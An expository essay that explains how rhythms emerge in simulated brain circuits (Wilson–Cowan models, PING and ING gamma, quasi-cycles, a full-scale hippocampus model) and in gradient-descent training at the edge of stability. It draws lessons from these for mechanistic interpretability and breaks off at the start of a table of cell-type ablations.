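# What explaining emergent rhythms in simulated brain circuits teaches mechanistic interpretability

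## Rhythms, simulated circuits and the problem of explaining what nobody designed

Brain rhythms, or neural oscillations, are repeating rises and falls in the electrical activity of groups of nerve cells. Adolf Beck described them in rabbits and dogs in 1890, Hans Berger observed them in people in 1924, and researchers have since found them in nearly every part of the brain. They also appear in computer simulations of brain tissue, including simulations that nobody programmed to produce a rhythm.

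The people who build a simulation of this kind write the equations for every cell, set every connection, and can print the value of any variable at any moment. A rhythm can still appear that they did not put in and cannot at first explain. Bezaire, Raikov and colleagues (2016), in *Interneuronal mechanisms of hippocampal theta oscillations in a full-scale model*, simulated part of the rodent hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, and a rhythm of several cycles per second arose without any rhythmic input. In 2024 the builders of another full-scale model of the same region wrote, in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus*, that what triggers this rhythm remained unclear after more than 80 years of research. They were referring to the living hippocampus, where outside pacemakers may contribute, but access to every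 variable in a simulation had evidently not settled the question.

People who study artificial neural networks are in much the same position. They can read every number in the system, and they find behaviour in it that nobody designed.

### Cells, models and recordings

A neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when input from other neurons pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. Spikes from an excitatory neuron make the receiving cells more likely to fire, and spikes from an inhibitory neuron make them less likely to. Most circuits contain both types, wired into an excitatory–inhibitory loop. The excitatory cells drive the inhibitory cells, which suppress the excitatory cells after a delay. Once the excitatory cells fall quiet, the inhibitory cells lose their drive, the suppression wears off, and the sequence can begin again. Whether the sequence keeps repeating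 or dies away after a few rounds depends on the strengths and delays of the connections, and nobody can tell which will happen by looking at a wiring diagram.

Modellers describe such circuits at two levels of detail. A spiking model records when each cell fires. A firing-rate model tracks only the average activity of each population. The best-known firing-rate model is the Wilson–Cowan equations, with one equation for the excitatory population and one for the inhibitory. In each, activity decays at a constant rate and rises with input along an S-shaped curve. The model is attractive because two equations are few enough to analyse on paper, but it contains no spikes. Wallace, Benayoun and colleagues (2011), in *Emergent Oscillations in Networks of Stochastic Spiking Neurons*, compared a spiking network with its Wilson–Cowan equations. The spiking network oscillated at about 68 cycles per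 second, while its excitatory cells fired, on average, 16 times per second. Each of those cells skipped most of the cycles, and none could oscillate alone.

In living tissue, the usual evidence for a rhythm is the local field potential, the voltage an electrode picks up in the fluid around the cells. In the cortex, it appears to come mainly from the membrane currents that follow synaptic input (Łęski, Lindén and colleagues, 2013, *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach*), though how large a region contributes is debated. Because the electrode averages over everything nearby, large inputs that reach different cells at different times may barely show, while smaller synchronous ones add up.

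To find a rhythm in such a signal, researchers compute its power spectrum, which splits the signal into sine waves and plots how much power each frequency contributes. Any signal can be split this way, so only a peak in the spectrum indicates a rhythm. Even a clear peak does not identify the cause. In the review *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, Wilson, Higgs and colleagues (2018) warn that an oscillation in the field potential implies no particular mechanism in cells or circuits.

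Two frequency bands, theta and gamma, recur in this literature. Theta runs from roughly 3 to 12 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) and is prominent in the rodent hippocampus when the animal is moving or in REM sleep. Gamma runs from roughly 30 to 100 Hz, and visual cortex produces it strongly when an animal or a person looks at moving stripes. The exact limits of both bands vary between studies.

### Limit cycles, imposed rhythms and noise

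The state of a two-population model is a point on a plane, with excitatory activity along one axis and inhibitory activity along the other, and it traces a path over time. If the path closes on itself, the activity repeats with some period T, so that x(t + T) = x(t) for every time t. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a limit cycle as a closed path that is isolated, meaning that neighbouring paths are not closed. The cycle is stable when nearby paths spiral in towards it. After a small push, activity on a stable cycle returns to the same loop with the same size and period, though perhaps ahead of or behind where it would have been.

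A limit cycle differs from the swing of an idealised frictionless spring because it is isolated. The spring also traces closed paths, but it has one for every size of swing, so a push moves it permanently onto a new one. The University of Warwick's *Nonlinear oscillations* explains that linear systems can only have closed paths of this kind. A limit cycle therefore requires some nonlinearity, such as the S-shaped response curve in the Wilson–Cowan equations.

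A circuit can also show a rhythm because its input has one. A light that flickers 60 times per second produces a 60 Hz response in visual cortex, which requires no oscillator in the brain. People often confuse resonance with entrainment. Resonance means that a circuit responds more strongly to some driving frequencies than to others, which it can do without any rhythm of its own. Entrainment means that an oscillator that is already running shifts its frequency and phase to match the drive. In *No Evidence for Entrainment*, Duecker, Gutteling and colleagues (2021) flickered moving patterns at 52 to 90 Hz in front of volunteers whose visual cortex was producing a gamma rhythm. The flicker response and the gamma rhythm coexisted, apparently from separate sources. A recording can thus contain one rhythm that the tissue generated and another, at a neighbouring frequency, that the experimenter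 imposed. Modellers can check where a rhythm comes from more easily than experimenters can, because they can feed a simulation purely random input and see whether the rhythm persists.

Noise is harder to rule out as the source of a rhythm. Some circuits have no limit cycle and, without noise, would settle to rest through a series of shrinking oscillations. Random spiking keeps restarting these oscillations, which produces an irregular but lasting rhythm near the same frequency. Wallace and colleagues call this a quasi-cycle. They obtained both a noisy limit cycle and a quasi-cycle from the same model by changing its parameters, and each gave a single main peak in the spectrum. The noisy limit cycle stayed coherent in phase for two to four periods and lost nearly all coherence by the sixth, whereas the quasi-cycle lost it within two or three. Added noise should weaken a limit cycle and strengthen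 a quasi-cycle, so Wallace and colleagues proposed injecting noisy current into tissue as a test. However, they found no sharp border between the two, since the peak in the spectrum moved smoothly as they varied the parameters from one regime to the other.

Some gamma rhythms in real brains may be quasi-cycles, with no underlying limit cycle. Spyropoulos, Saponati and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous variability in gamma dynamics described by a damped harmonic oscillator*, found that gamma in the visual cortex of awake monkeys closely matches a damped oscillator driven by noise. Theorists are still working out what noise must do to sustain such a rhythm. *Noise seeded oscillators* (2026) considers the case in which fluctuations act on only some of a system's variables.

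Noise with no preferred frequency can also mislead researchers, because it looks wavy once it is filtered to the gamma band. Spyropoulos and colleagues applied an established cycle-detection method to their recordings and found that larger cycles lasted longer, with a correlation of 0.36 while the monkeys viewed a stimulus. The correlation was 0.61 before the stimulus, when the spectrum had no gamma peak. Synthetic noise also gave a positive correlation. The correlation was therefore not evidence that the recordings contained real cycles.

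### What "emergent" means

Limit cycles and quasi-cycles both arise from the interaction of parts that do not oscillate, and neuroscientists call both emergent. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gave an exact sense to this word, which has a reputation for vagueness. In a system whose parts change state according to fixed rules, a property of the whole is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from those rules and the external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state, whatever flows in from outside and any chance events. Simulating means applying the rules step by step, so the work grows in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see. Unlike strong emergence, weak emergence does not credit wholes with causal powers that nothing about their parts could account for.

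Bedau's standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A row of three live cells flips between horizontal and vertical forever. Anyone can work this out on paper in two steps, so the flipping is not weakly emergent, even though it is a rhythm that nobody wrote into the rules. The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern, throws out debris in all directions and settles down only after 1,103 steps. The only known way to discover this is to run it, so its behaviour is weakly emergent.

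*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002) defines weak emergence by which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Discovering a short-cut derivation therefore changes which properties people believe to be emergent, but not which properties are. So if someone derives a brain circuit's rhythm from a few equations, the rhythm was never weakly emergent.

That verdict applies only to the exact property and system that someone's derivation covers. The Wilson–Cowan equations for the network of Wallace and colleagues have a limit cycle at 89 Hz, but the spiking network oscillated at 68 Hz because noise pushed its activity onto longer, slower loops. For the noisiest networks, Wallace and colleagues knew of no approximation that gave useful predictions, so they ran simulations. It seems that a network's oscillation can be derivable, at least approximately,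 even when its precise frequency is not. Bedau allows for such cases by treating emergence as a matter of degree, with a weaker grade for properties that have a short derivation in principle but that people must simulate in practice.

Some philosophers object that weak emergence, because it is defined by what one can derive, concerns only knowledge and not the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports this objection, though it defends a version of the idea. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, replies that the complexity lies in the network of causes, regardless of who studies it. He had argued earlier that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. The reply is reasonable, but it is difficult in practice to show that a rhythm is weakly emergent, because one must show that no short derivation exists. For the Game of Life, mathematicians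 can prove that no general method will tell whether an arbitrary pattern ever stabilises. Neuroscientists who call a simulated rhythm emergent do not normally attempt that kind of proof. They use the word more loosely, for a regular oscillation of network activity that nobody set up any single part or input to produce. In this sense a rhythm is still emergent after someone derives it, because the derivation doesn't change how it arose.

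Bedau's account also helps with the puzzle of the readable simulation. Running the simulation is a complete derivation of the rhythm, but Bedau concedes that such derivations can be too detailed for anyone to survey and can obscure simpler explanations that would hold across many systems. A modeller can therefore deduce the rhythm by running the program and still not understand it.

### Four questions about one rhythm

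The question "Why does this circuit oscillate?" combines several questions that need different evidence. In *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) sort theories by whether they explain what a phenomenon is, how it comes about, or why it is there. In *Combining Theory, Model, and Experiment*, modellers of theta used Aristotle's four causes for the same purpose, distinguishing, among other things, what triggers a rhythm from what it is made of. For an emergent rhythm, four questions are worth separating.

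One question is why the cells produce a rhythm at all, when they might have fallen silent or fired irregularly. An answer gives the conditions under which steady activity becomes unstable, or under which noise can keep a damped oscillation going.

A rhythm's frequency needs its own explanation. In the model of Wallace and colleagues, stronger connections from inhibitory to excitatory cells slowed the rhythm without abolishing it. In some earlier models, the frequency depended mainly on the delay with which inhibitory cells act on one another. A change that shifts the frequency in one model may therefore have little effect in another. The hippocampus has at least two types of theta, which differ in frequency and occur in different behavioural states. This led Skinner, Rich and colleagues (2021) to study frequency control separately in *A Hypothesis for Theta Rhythm Frequency Control in CA1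 Microcircuits*.

Another question is which parts produce the rhythm. This is often the hardest of the four to answer, even though it sounds the most straightforward, because the rhythm need not be present in any single part. Wallace and colleagues, for example, could not detect the population's rhythm in the spikes of single neurons during quasi-cycles. Knowing that a rhythm depends on a part also doesn't reveal the part's causal role, that is, what it contributes. Silencing the cells that time the rhythm will stop it, but so will silencing cells that merely keep the others excited enough to fire.

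Finally, one can know exactly how a circuit generates a rhythm without knowing whether the rhythm does anything for the animal. Field potentials are mostly a by-product of neurons' signals to one another, and they do not travel from one brain area to the next. Wilson and colleagues argue that a rhythm has effects only if it shifts the timing of spikes in the neurons that receive it, and some types of cell follow a given rhythm while their neighbours do not. Researchers still dispute what function gamma rhythms serve.

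### Mechanistic interpretability

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method by explaining what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts and computations.

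Researchers start with activations, the values that a network's units take while it processes an input. They look in them for features, which are properties of the input, such as the language of a text, that the network represents internally. A feature often corresponds to a pattern across many units and only sometimes to a single unit. In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a set of features or units, together with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by intervening on it. They may set a part's output to zero, which is one form of ablation, or replace it with the value it had on a different input, and then see how the network's behaviour changes.

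Much of this resembles what neuroscientists do when they record from cells, trace connections and silence parts of a brain, partly because neuroscience inspired some interpretability methods. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) count these methods among neuroscience's existing contributions to AI safety, under assurance, the task of verifying that a system works as intended. They also propose using interpretability methods in neuroscience. Simulated brain circuits are a closer comparison than living brains because a modeller, like an interpretability researcher, can read and change any part of the system and rerun the experiment exactly.

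The comparison has limits. Training selects a network's weights for performance on a task, so researchers can measure whether removing a part makes the network worse at it. Many simulated circuits have no task. Their builders take the connections from anatomy, so these models are poorly suited to testing whether a rhythm is useful. Also, not every artificial network can oscillate, because oscillation requires feedback over time. Recurrent networks have this feedback because they receive their own earlier activity as input at each step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes a trained recurrent network that cycles almost regularly between states, sustained by noise and without periodic input.

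## Deriving a rhythm from equations

When a circuit is small enough, algebra alone can show why it oscillates and at what frequency. The standard example is the Wilson–Cowan model, which has two equations, one for each population of neurons. Neither population can oscillate alone, so any rhythm has to come from how they are connected.

### A rhythm from two populations

Let E and I stand for the average activity of the excitatory and inhibitory cells. A simple version of the model is

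τE′ = −E + f(aE − bI + P)

τI′ = −I + f(cE)

Here E′ and I′ are rates of change, and τ is the time each population takes to respond to its input. The constant a is how strongly the excitatory cells excite one another, b is how strongly the inhibitory cells inhibit them, and c is how strongly the excitatory cells drive the inhibitory cells. P is a steady outside drive, and f is the S-shaped response curve.

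Suppose the circuit has a resting state in which E and I stay constant. To test its stability, push the activity slightly away from rest and see whether the disturbance grows. Call the small departures of E and I from rest x and y. Over a short enough range the response curve is nearly a straight line, and we can take its slope to be 1 for both populations. The equations then become

τx′ = (a − 1)x − by

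τy′ = cx − y

If bc is larger than a²/4, the solutions are oscillations with angular frequency √(bc − a²/4)/τ and amplitude proportional to exp((a − 2)t/2τ). A disturbance therefore dies away when a is below 2 and grows when a is above 2. At a = 2, the angular frequency is √(bc − 1)/τ, so an oscillation begins there only if bc is greater than 1. If bc is smaller than 1, the resting state becomes unstable before a reaches 2, at a = 1 + bc, and the activity moves to a different level without oscillating.

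This transition from rest to rhythm is a Hopf bifurcation. *Rosetta Stone of Neural Mass Models* (Castaldo, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2025) states the general condition that the diagonal entries in the linear equations' table of coefficients must sum to zero and the table's determinant must be positive. In the example, the sum is a − 2 and the determinant is bc + 1 − a, which gives the same two requirements.

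With bc = 10 and τ = 10 ms, the angular frequency at a = 2 is 300 radians per second, or about 48 Hz, which is in the gamma band. Halving τ doubles the frequency to about 95 Hz. If a is 1.8, a disturbance still oscillates at about 48 Hz, but each cycle is 81% as large as the one before, so after ten cycles the oscillation is about an eighth of its original size. If a is 2.2, each cycle is about 24% larger than the one before.

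In the linear equations, this growth would continue forever, but the response curve flattens at both ends. As the swings get larger, the excitatory cells spend more of each cycle on the flatter parts of the curve, so the average slope falls below 1. Growth stops roughly when a times the average slope falls back to 2, which for a = 2.2 happens at an average slope of about 0.91. Smaller oscillations grow to the size at which this happens and larger ones shrink to it, so the circuit has a stable limit cycle.

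The formula gives the rhythm's frequency at onset, but the fully grown rhythm is slower. If f is the hyperbolic tangent, a common S-shaped curve, and b equals c, averaging over a cycle gives an estimate of about 43 Hz for the limit cycle at a = 2.2. Castaldo and colleagues note that the shape of f at the resting state determines which of two kinds of Hopf bifurcation occurs, one in which the rhythm grows smoothly from nothing as a passes 2 or one in which it appears suddenly at a large size.

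### PING and ING

Cortical gamma rhythms have two main explanations of this type. In pyramidal–interneuronal gamma, or PING, the rhythm comes from the loop between excitatory pyramidal cells and inhibitory interneurons. In interneuron gamma, or ING, it comes from the interneurons inhibiting one another. Xiao-Jing Wang and György Buzsáki, Miles Whittington and Roger Traub, and Christoph Börgers and Nancy Kopell did much of the early work on these mechanisms.

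A PING cycle is one round of the excitatory–inhibitory loop, which begins when outside drive makes the excitatory cells fire. After both populations fall quiet, the excitatory cells can't fire again until the inhibition has decayed far enough. HNN's *GUI Tutorial of Gamma Rhythms*, a guide to a program for simulating cortical circuits, puts this wait at about 25 ms, which gives a rhythm near 40 Hz. On this account, the frequency depends mainly on how quickly inhibition decays, but also on how excitable the excitatory cells are, because more excitable cells can fire before the inhibition has fully decayed.

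The tutorial's simulations support part of this account. Random input to the excitatory cells produced a rhythm at about 55 Hz. Shortening the decay time of inhibition from 5 ms to 2 ms raised the frequency, as the account predicts, but only to about 60 Hz. The two-population model behaves similarly if only the inhibitory population becomes faster. With a = 2, halving that population's response time raises the frequency from 48 to 67 Hz, well short of double, and the oscillation then dies away.

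Making the excitatory cells more excitable with a steady current slowed the rhythm from 55 to 48 Hz, the opposite of the expected effect, and a stronger current slowed it to 44 Hz. HNN attributes the slowing to the excitatory cells recruiting the inhibitory cells more strongly. Making the connection from excitatory to inhibitory cells ten times weaker slowed the rhythm further, to 40 Hz, although that explanation might suggest it would speed up, because the inhibitory cells took longer to respond. The simulated circuit is deliberately unrealistic, with no connections between its two layers or among its excitatory cells. Even so, a correct description of the cycle was not enough to predict whether the frequency would rise or fall.

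ING needs no excitatory cells except any that supply the drive. Steady input makes the inhibitory cells fire, and their spikes silence the whole population after a short delay. The inhibition then wears off in all of them at about the same time, so they fire together again. Excitatory cells that receive this inhibition follow the rhythm but don't help produce it.

A firing-rate model of a single population with one variable cannot oscillate without the delay. One such model is τI′ = −I + f(P − gI(t − d)), where g is the strength of inhibition and d is its delay. When f has slope 1, a rhythm begins at g = √(1 + ω²τ²), where the angular frequency ω satisfies ωτ = −tan(ωd). For τ = 10 ms and d = 2 ms, the rhythm begins at g ≈ 8.5, with a frequency of about 134 Hz. Doubling the delay lowers the required g to about 4.6 and the frequency to about 71 Hz. At onset, the period is always between two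 and four times the delay, so short delays make ING fast.

In a network of spiking cells, the rhythm's frequency also depends on the time course of the inhibitory input. In *Identifying anatomical origins of coexisting oscillations in the cortical microcircuit*, Bos, Diesmann and Helias (2015) calculated that an ING rhythm in their model should run at about 288 Hz if synaptic currents decay with a time constant of 0.5 ms, and at 127, 97 and 80 Hz for time constants of 2, 3 and 4 ms. They associate ING with frequencies above 70 Hz and PING with those between 30 and 70 Hz, but these ranges depend on assumed delays and time constants, so a rhythm's frequency alone is weak evidence of its mechanism.

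The connections a rhythm depends on are a better guide to its mechanism. A PING rhythm should survive the loss of connections among inhibitory cells, but an ING rhythm should not. When the HNN tutorial removes these connections from its PING network, the rhythm persists but becomes noisier and drifts in frequency. The connections therefore helped the inhibitory cells fire together but did not generate the rhythm. Testing the two accounts in living tissue is harder, because experimenters can rarely remove one type of connection without affecting others.

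### Rhythms in which each cell fires rarely

Both mechanisms are easiest to picture if every cell fires once per cycle, and theorists first worked them out for this fully synchronised case. Cells in the living cortex mostly fire irregularly and much less often. Nicolas Brunel and Vincent Hakim developed theory for networks whose population activity oscillates even though each cell fires rarely and irregularly.

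In such a network, each cell's input fluctuates strongly, and the cell spikes only when a fluctuation crosses the threshold. The rhythm slightly raises and lowers the average input to all the cells, so it changes the probability of a spike without determining which cells will fire. Suppose that each of 1,000 excitatory cells has a 10% chance of firing in a given cycle. On average 100 of them fire, and chance typically moves this total up or down by only about 10. The inhibitory cells therefore receive a fairly regular volley on every cycle. The loop that sustains the rhythm depends on these totals, so the rhythm persists even though each excitatory cell fires in only about one cycle in ten.

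The cortex model of Bos and colleagues behaves this way. It oscillates at about 64 Hz, but its populations' average firing rates range from 0.9 to 8.6 Hz, so even in the most active population a cell fires on average about once every seven cycles. The researchers measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between a cell's spikes by their mean, which gives 0 for perfectly regular spikes and 1 for completely random ones. Most populations scored around 0.8, and the two with low rates scored around 0.55. Nearly all the power in the population's spectrum came from correlations between cells, and very little came from the timing of each cell's own spikes.

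### Tracing a rhythm to particular connections

Bos and colleagues used a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann built from more than 50 anatomical and physiological studies. The model has 77,169 cells in four layers of cortex, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. Besides the peak at 64 Hz, its spectrum has one between 235 and 303 Hz. Each population passes its rhythm on to the others, so both peaks appear in all eight populations and the spectra do not show where either rhythm starts.

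The researchers first reduced the tens of thousands of equations to eight, one for each population. They calculated each population's average firing rate from the mean and variance of its input. Then they calculated how strongly, and with what lag, each population responds to a small oscillation in its input at each frequency. They combined these responses with the numbers and strengths of the connections to get an 8 × 8 matrix for each frequency, which describes how a fluctuation in one population affects the others.

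Such a matrix has modes, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape as they pass through the connections. Each pass multiplies a mode by a number called its eigenvalue, λ, which can change the mode's size and timing. If λ is exactly 1, the pattern returns unchanged and sustains itself. If λ is close to 1, the pattern fades slowly, and random spiking keeps restarting it. The network amplifies fluctuations in that mode by a factor of 1/|1 − λ|, which is 2 when λ is 0.5 and 10 when λ is 0.9. A spectral peak occurs at the frequency where some eigenvalue passes closest to 1. The 64 Hz rhythm faded in this way, so it is a quasi-cycle and not a limit cycle.

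To trace a peak to particular connections, the researchers calculated how far a small change in each connection would move the eigenvalue. A shift towards or away from 1 changes the peak's height, and a shift at right angles to that changes its frequency. The height of the 64 Hz peak depended mostly on connections between layer 4 and the combined layers 2 and 3, and its frequency mostly on connections within those layers. The rhythm needed both parts, because in isolation layers 2 and 3 gave only a small peak near 87 Hz and layer 4 gave no peak in this range. The faster rhythm came from the inhibitory cells of layer 4 acting on one another, which is ING.

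Bos and colleagues then tested these results in the full spiking simulation. Their calculation correctly predicted that adding connections among the inhibitory cells of layer 4 would reduce the height and frequency of the 64 Hz peak. Changing the number of these connections by only 10% could cut the peak to 7% of its original height and shift it by 11 Hz. The calculation also correctly predicted that removing some connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells in layer 5 would strengthen slow fluctuations without affecting frequencies above 20 Hz.

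In another test, they began with no connections between the populations and added them back in order of calculated importance. The five most important connections for the height of the peak, together with the eight most important for its frequency, restored at least 95% of the original frequency and 83% of the height on a logarithmic scale. They call this set a minimal circuit, but they do not report removing each of its connections in turn, so some may be unnecessary for the rhythm. In the full network, removing a single connection, from the excitatory cells of layers 2 and 3 to the inhibitory cells of layer 4, eliminated the peak.

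When the researchers removed a connection, they replaced its input with random spikes of the same mean and variance. The receiving cells kept their usual firing rates and lost only the timing information that the connection had carried. This helps separate connections that carry the rhythm from those that only keep cells active. It also limits the result, since the minimal circuit would probably behave differently without the replacement input.

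The method assumes, as approximations, that each cell has many weakly correlated inputs and that populations respond almost linearly to fluctuations. These assumptions worked well for the 64 Hz peak. For the fast peak, one eigenvalue had moved slightly past 1, where a linear system's oscillations would keep growing and only the cells' nonlinearity limits them. There the theory captured only the general tendencies. The tests compared the theory with the model from which it was derived, so they show that it describes the model correctly, but not that real cortex produces gamma in the same layers.

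### The oscillation of gradient descent

Training an artificial neural network also involves feedback, because the weights after one step determine the direction of the next. The basic method is gradient descent. At each step, a program calculates how the network's error, or loss, would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

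For a single weight x with loss ½sx², the slope of the loss is sx, where s measures how sharply the loss curves. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with x − ηsx, which multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If ηs is below 1, x moves steadily towards the minimum at 0. If ηs is between 1 and 2, x overshoots to the other side at every step but lands closer to 0 each time. If ηs is above 2, x lands further away each time. With η = 0.1, this happens when s is above 20. At s = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, so a weight that starts at 1 moves to −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.331, and its size keeps growing without limit.

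The loss of a network with many weights curves by different amounts in different directions. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) explains that the same rule applies along each of the main directions of curvature. By this rule, training should work only while the largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, stays below 2/η.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and several co-authors reported that the sharpness of real networks tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, the limit, and then hovers there. They named this condition the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run of an image-recognition network with η = 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to swing from side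 to side by growing amounts, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness suddenly dropped below the limit and the swings shrank. Similar episodes continued for the rest of training, but the loss fell overall. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows another network, trained with η = 0.5, whose sharpness levelled off near the predicted 4.

In 2023, Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the sudden drop. The simple formula treats curvature as fixed, but in a real network it varies from place to place. The loss ½yx², with weights x and y, illustrates the effect. Its curvature in the x direction is y, which is itself a weight. Its slope in the y direction is ½x², which is positive whichever side of the valley x is on, so each swing lowers y even though the swings in x cancel out over time. With η = 0.1 and a starting point of x = 1 and y = 21, the curvature falls to 19.9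 after ten steps. By then the swing has grown to about 1.8, and it shrinks from there.

A large network behaves in much the same way. The swings add a push towards lower sharpness, in proportion to the square of their size, and ordinary training pushes the sharpness back up. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write this loop as two equations. If A is the size of the swings and q = ηs − 2 is the excess sharpness, then

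A′ = qA

q′ = η(r − ½ηcA²)

Here r is how much ordinary training raises the sharpness per step, and c is how strongly the swings lower it. The equations have the same form as predator-prey equations. Excess sharpness makes the swings grow, and the swings then reduce the excess.

There are therefore two oscillations. The weights swing from side to side every two steps, and the size of the swings rises and falls over a much longer cycle. For small departures from balance, the longer cycle has an angular frequency of √(2ηr) per step. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness that rises by 0.05 per step, it would last about 200 steps. The equations allow a closed path of any size, as with a frictionless spring, so this is not a limit cycle. Regis and Chewi note that when the swings are large, r does not stay constant and the paths shrink over time.

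### Predicting the path of training

Following every swing is difficult, especially when several directions reach the limit at once and affect one another. Cohen and colleagues therefore derived an equation for the average path, which they call a central flow. It combines ordinary descent with a steady push towards lower sharpness. The strength of the push depends on the variance of the swings, which they set to the only value that keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/η. They take this limit from observation, so they assume the hovering rather than derive it.

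Given that assumption, the predictions are accurate. Across six kinds of network, the central flow generally stayed close to the real path of the weights, while an equation for descent without swings drifted far from it. The central flow also predicted the variance of the swings and the smoothed curve of the loss. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports similar agreement for three networks, though the experimenters had to modify one of them to make its loss smooth.

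An explicit equation also lets researchers delete one of its terms. Cohen and colleagues did this for RMSProp, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. When they removed the term that pushes towards lower curvature, the predicted path entered sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps, and training slowed. No one could run this experiment on the real optimiser, because its swings always produce the push.

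The predictions are less accurate at high learning rates, after very large swings, and in networks whose activation functions have a sharp corner. They are also less accurate for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, than for squared error. The tests used small networks and calculated each step from the whole training set, whereas most training in practice uses a random sample at each step.

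Later work has removed some of these limits. Regis and Chewi extended central flows to optimisers that carry over part of the previous step (momentum), including the widely used Adam. They also improved an alternative called rod flow, which follows the midpoint of two successive steps and the distance between them. In their tests of gradient descent on three networks, both methods stayed more than ten times closer to the real path than the equation without swings, and rod flow was the more accurate on two of the networks. On one network they continued training until more directions reached the limit, and the error rose about tenfold with the second direction and about twofold with the third. Neither method yet covers training on random samples, and nobody has proved that either must follow the real path.

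These derivations explain training, not the resulting network. Cohen and colleagues treat the loss as a black box and note that their theory does not show how different layers contribute to rising or falling sharpness. In this respect, their theory is less informative than the analysis of the cortex model, which ended with a list of connections.

### Whether a given network meets the conditions

A derivation gives the conditions for an oscillation and a law for its frequency, but it cannot show that a particular network meets those conditions. In the two-population model, a = 2.2 produces a rhythm only because the response curve is assumed to have a slope of 1 at the resting state. If the slope is 0.8, oscillation requires a to exceed 2.5, so the same circuit settles to rest. The slope depends on the outside drive P, which determines where on the curve the resting state lies, so a complete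 list of connections would not be enough to tell whether the circuit oscillates.

Small errors can matter as much as missing information. Bos and colleagues found that the cortex model, with its original settings, was very close to the onset of sustained oscillation. To stabilise it, they removed 15% of the connections from inhibitory to excitatory cells in layer 4, adjusted the outside input to compensate, and made the delays more varied. Anatomists' estimates of connection numbers could easily be wrong by that much, and if they are, we can't tell from the data behind the model which side of the boundary real tissue is on.

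The edge of stability has a similar gap. Training reaches it only if the sharpness rises to 2/η. Cohen and colleagues say that theory does not yet explain why sharpness tends to rise in neural networks, so researchers have to measure the sharpness in each case. The limit can also be wrong for other optimisers. *The Road Taken* (2026) tested a generalised version of the limit on several optimisers, using a ratio that should equal 1 at the edge. For AdaGrad, which reduces the step size as past gradients accumulate, the ratio was 1.42 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 21.07 at a learning rate of 0.1.

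## Switching off cell types in a full-scale model of the hippocampus

Deriving a rhythm from equations becomes impractical when a circuit has many kinds of cell, each with its own electrical behaviour and wiring. Modellers often use ablation instead, as Bezaire and colleagues did to study the theta rhythm in their model of CA1, the main output region of the hippocampus.

### Theta without an outside pacemaker

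For decades, the leading view was that theta came to the hippocampus from outside, mainly from the medial septum, whose cells fire in time with the rhythm. Goutagny, Jackson and Williams (2009), in *Self-generated theta oscillations in the hippocampus*, tested this by removing the whole hippocampus from young rats and keeping it alive in a dish. Within an hour, CA1 produced a steady rhythm at about 5 Hz with no input from the septum. It did so even when they cut away CA3, the neighbouring region that supplies most of CA1's input. Drugs that block fast excitation or fast inhibition abolished the rhythm. When they blocked activity in the middle of the hippocampus, the two ends kept oscillating, but at frequencies about 1.3 Hz apart. CA1 therefore seems to contain several theta generators that normally synchronize with each other.

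The experiment showed that CA1 can produce theta by itself, but not which of its cells are responsible. Bezaire and colleagues built a model to find out. It has 338,740 cells, of which 311,500 are excitatory pyramidal cells and the rest are inhibitory interneurons of eight types. About 5.2 billion synapses connect them to one another and to their inputs. Simulating four seconds took about four hours on roughly 3,000 processors. The modellers took the numbers of cells and connections from published measurements and did not adjust them to obtain a rhythm.

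The modellers did adjust the input, which came from 454,700 artificial cells firing at random. They varied the cells' average firing rate until theta appeared. When each input cell fired an average of 0.65 times per second, the strongest rhythm in the pyramidal cells' spiking was at 7.8 Hz.

This rate gives about 37,900 input spikes per theta cycle. Bezaire and colleagues estimated that a living CA1 receives about 37,750. Their estimate includes 32,750 spikes from CA3, which assumes that 4% of CA3's cells are active in each cycle and fire four spikes each. The experiment behind the four-spike figure found *up to* four. At two spikes each, the total would be about 21,400. The close match therefore shows little more than that the model's input is of a plausible size.

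### Muting one cell type at a time

Bezaire and colleagues then muted each cell type in turn. The muted cells still received input and fired, but their spikes had no effect on other cells. The researchers measured theta as the peak power of the pyramidal cells' spiking between 5 and 10 Hz.

The interneuron types differ in their electrical behaviour and in which part of a pyramidal cell they inhibit. Basket cells, for example, inhibit the cell body, and axo-axonic cells inhibit the start of the axon, where spikes begin. The two kinds of basket cell are named after the molecule they contain, either parvalbumin (PV) or cholecystokinin (CCK). The percentages and ratios below come from Bezaire and colleagues' published power values.

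| Cell type muted | Theta power, as % of intact network | Strongest frequency overall | Power at that frequency, relative to the intact network's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 7.8 Hz | 1 |
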